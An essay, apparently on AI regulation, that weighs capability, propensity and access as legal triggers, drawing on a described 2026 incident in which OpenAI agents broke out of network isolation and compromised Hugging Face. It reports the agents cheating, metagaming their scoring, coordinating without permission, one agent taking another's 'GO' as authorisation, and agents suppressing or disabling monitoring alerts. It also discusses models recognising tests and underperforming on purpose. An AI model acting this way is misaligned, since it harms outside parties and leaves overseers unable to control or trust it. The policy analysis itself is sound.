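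OpenAI had software for monitoring a model's written reasoning but had not used it on these tests. The company says the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. This is encouraging, but OpenAI improved the software during its investigation using what it had learned about the July incident, so the software may miss a different kind of misbehaviour.

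OpenAI considers the incident a failure of alignment as much as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI* report. The models had developed a tendency to cheat, persist with apparently impossible tasks and communicate without permission. OpenAI found that some of these tendencies became more common during training. It asked two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune (2026). Their report can help explain how the agents cooperated that week, but the account of training in May and June comes mainly from OpenAI.

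The attack probably required capability, propensity and access. It would probably have failed or never begun if the models had been poor hackers, had stopped when a task seemed impossible, or had worked behind stronger barriers. The choice of what triggers regulation therefore depends less on which factor caused the attack than on what a regulator can check in time. Regulators can use capability to identify which developers need strong containment, and access rules to specify what that containment must do.

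OpenAI's new internal policy bases its monitoring requirements on both a model's capability and its use. It requires monitoring of written reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools during training or evaluation. For models as capable as Astra, it extends the requirement to all work with tools. The company does not need to decide beforehand whether a model is likely to misbehave. A law could use the same structure, but it would have to define "as capable as" more precisely than a company needs to for its own staff.

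OpenAI had tried to disconnect its agents from the internet, but they reached it through a service that OpenAI provided for installing software. An access rule that only required disconnection would therefore not have been enough. A useful rule would have to cover such indirect connections, require someone to test the barriers, and require the developer to stop the agents when a barrier failed. Inspectors could check all of this without knowing a model's aims, but they would need considerable technical skill.

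### Propensity as a trigger

If propensity contributed to the incidents, a law might apply directly to models that tend to misbehave. OpenAI has already held back a model for this reason. In September 2026, Reuters reported that the company had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. A capability test could not have revealed this problem, because a very capable model can still stay within its instructions.

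The EU's Code of Practice gives propensity a more limited role, as one of several sources of systemic risk that a provider should consider. The model's capabilities determine whether the provider has the relevant duties, and propensity affects only what the provider must examine. SB 53 treats propensity similarly. A developer may have to report that its model deceived it, but only if the compute threshold already covers that developer.

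One good reason for this limited role is that a model's propensity depends heavily on the system around it. After the July incident, OpenAI measured how often a model compromised infrastructure during ExploitGym tests. The rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software. If the rate fell from one run in 100 to one in 10,000, a law that applied at a rate of one in 1,000 or more would cover the model in the laboratory but not in ChatGPT.

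That result might be sensible if the law applied to systems, because the version in ChatGPT would be less likely to misbehave. But the number of runs also matters. A laboratory that ran the riskier version 1,000 times could expect about ten incidents, while a company that ran the safer version a million times could expect about 100. A legal limit on the rate alone would therefore allow the company more incidents than the laboratory.

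Rare behaviour is also hard to detect. If a model misbehaves in one run out of 1,000, there is still a 37% chance that 1,000 independent test runs will show nothing wrong. Testers would need about 3,000 runs without an incident to be 95% confident that the rate was below one in 1,000, and about 30,000 for a rate of one in 10,000. The agents in July also influenced one another, so their runs were not independent, and testing them one at a time would have missed some of what they did together.

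In one case, an agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board, and the first treated this as authorisation and continued. A test that checked only whether a single agent would attack an outside company might have recorded the hesitation but missed that the agent would continue after a message from another agent.

Ball and Ramakrishnan's objection applies here too, because a developer would have less reason to look for a bad tendency if finding it brought new duties. The law could reduce this problem by requiring every developer above a capability threshold to look. If the results were bad, it could then require corrections or delay a release, as OpenAI did voluntarily with GPT-6.1 Astra.

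Emergency powers to stop a model also depend partly on its behaviour. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan bill from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down problematic models, according to the Los Angeles Times column. This could limit the damage from a model that is still misbehaving. But in July, OpenAI detected the suspicious activity about a week after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and officials would have needed to know about the agents before they could stop them.

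### Models that recognise tests

A test of propensity relies on the model behaving much the same way when nobody is testing it. Bengio and colleagues warn in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that models increasingly distinguish between tests and real deployment, so dangerous abilities could go undetected. A model that recognises a test might follow instructions more carefully than usual. It might also perform below its real ability, which would weaken capability tests too.

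OpenAI calls it metagaming when a model tries to score better by reasoning explicitly about how its developer trains or evaluates it. In July, metagaming made the agents behave worse. They kept attacking Hugging Face because of what they believed the scoring software would check. The incident is good evidence that models can reason about a test and act on their conclusions, but not that these models behaved well in tests and badly elsewhere.

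A model's ability to recognise tests does not affect a compute count, which depends on the chips a developer uses and how long they run. Compute counts have this advantage over both kinds of behavioural test only because they do not measure the model's behaviour. A regulator can use them to decide which models to examine, but then has to rely on tests that a model may recognise.

Access rules are partly protected from this problem because a model cannot attack through a network connection it does not have, however well it behaved in tests. Monitoring is less secure because it depends on signs that the model produces. According to the state's complaint, as described in Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI reported in early October that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring.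 OpenAI later found, according to the same complaint, that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. An access rule should therefore not rely on monitoring alone for the most capable models.

### Harmless models under a rule that ignores intent

One objection to regulating AI by capability is that most capable models may never cause serious harm. If a law covered 100 models and only three would ever cause a major incident, the developers of the other 97 would pay to comply without preventing an incident. A state that plans around its neighbours' capabilities can likewise spend heavily on defence against countries that never meant to attack.

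Supporters of capability triggers can reply that the duties need not be the same for every model. A developer planning a large training run might only have to notify the regulator and protect the weights. If tests showed strong hacking ability, the developer would also have to isolate the model and monitor its use of tools. If the model then acted outside its instructions, the developer might have to stop the affected work, report the incident and fix the problem before continuing. The law would start with capability because a regulator can estimate it early, and would use evidence about propensity as it became available.

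Grading the duties weakens the objection but doesn't remove it. Strong containment is burdensome even for a company that wants it. OpenAI says its new controls required substantial engineering effort and delayed its frontier research, and it put its largest planned training run of one kind on hold while it checked its safeguards. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI also expects staff to pause the relevant activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, so some pauses will interrupt harmless work.

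The lowest level of duties also needs some containment. If it required only a notice, a dangerous model that performed badly on purpose would stay at that level unrestrained. Basic limits on internet access during tests would cost much less than full isolation, and would protect against honest mistakes by the developer as well as misbehaviour by the model.

Developers should be able to leave the higher levels too, as Heim and Koessler recommend. But a record of good behaviour is weak proof of safety when misbehaviour is rare and a model may recognise a test. A developer has a better case if skilled testers repeatedly fail to bring out a dangerous ability, or if the model runs where it could do little damage even if it tried. The tutoring company could probably show that a homework helper with no tools or internet access could do little damage. The developer would find this harder to show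 for the same model when it writes and runs code on the developer's own research systems.
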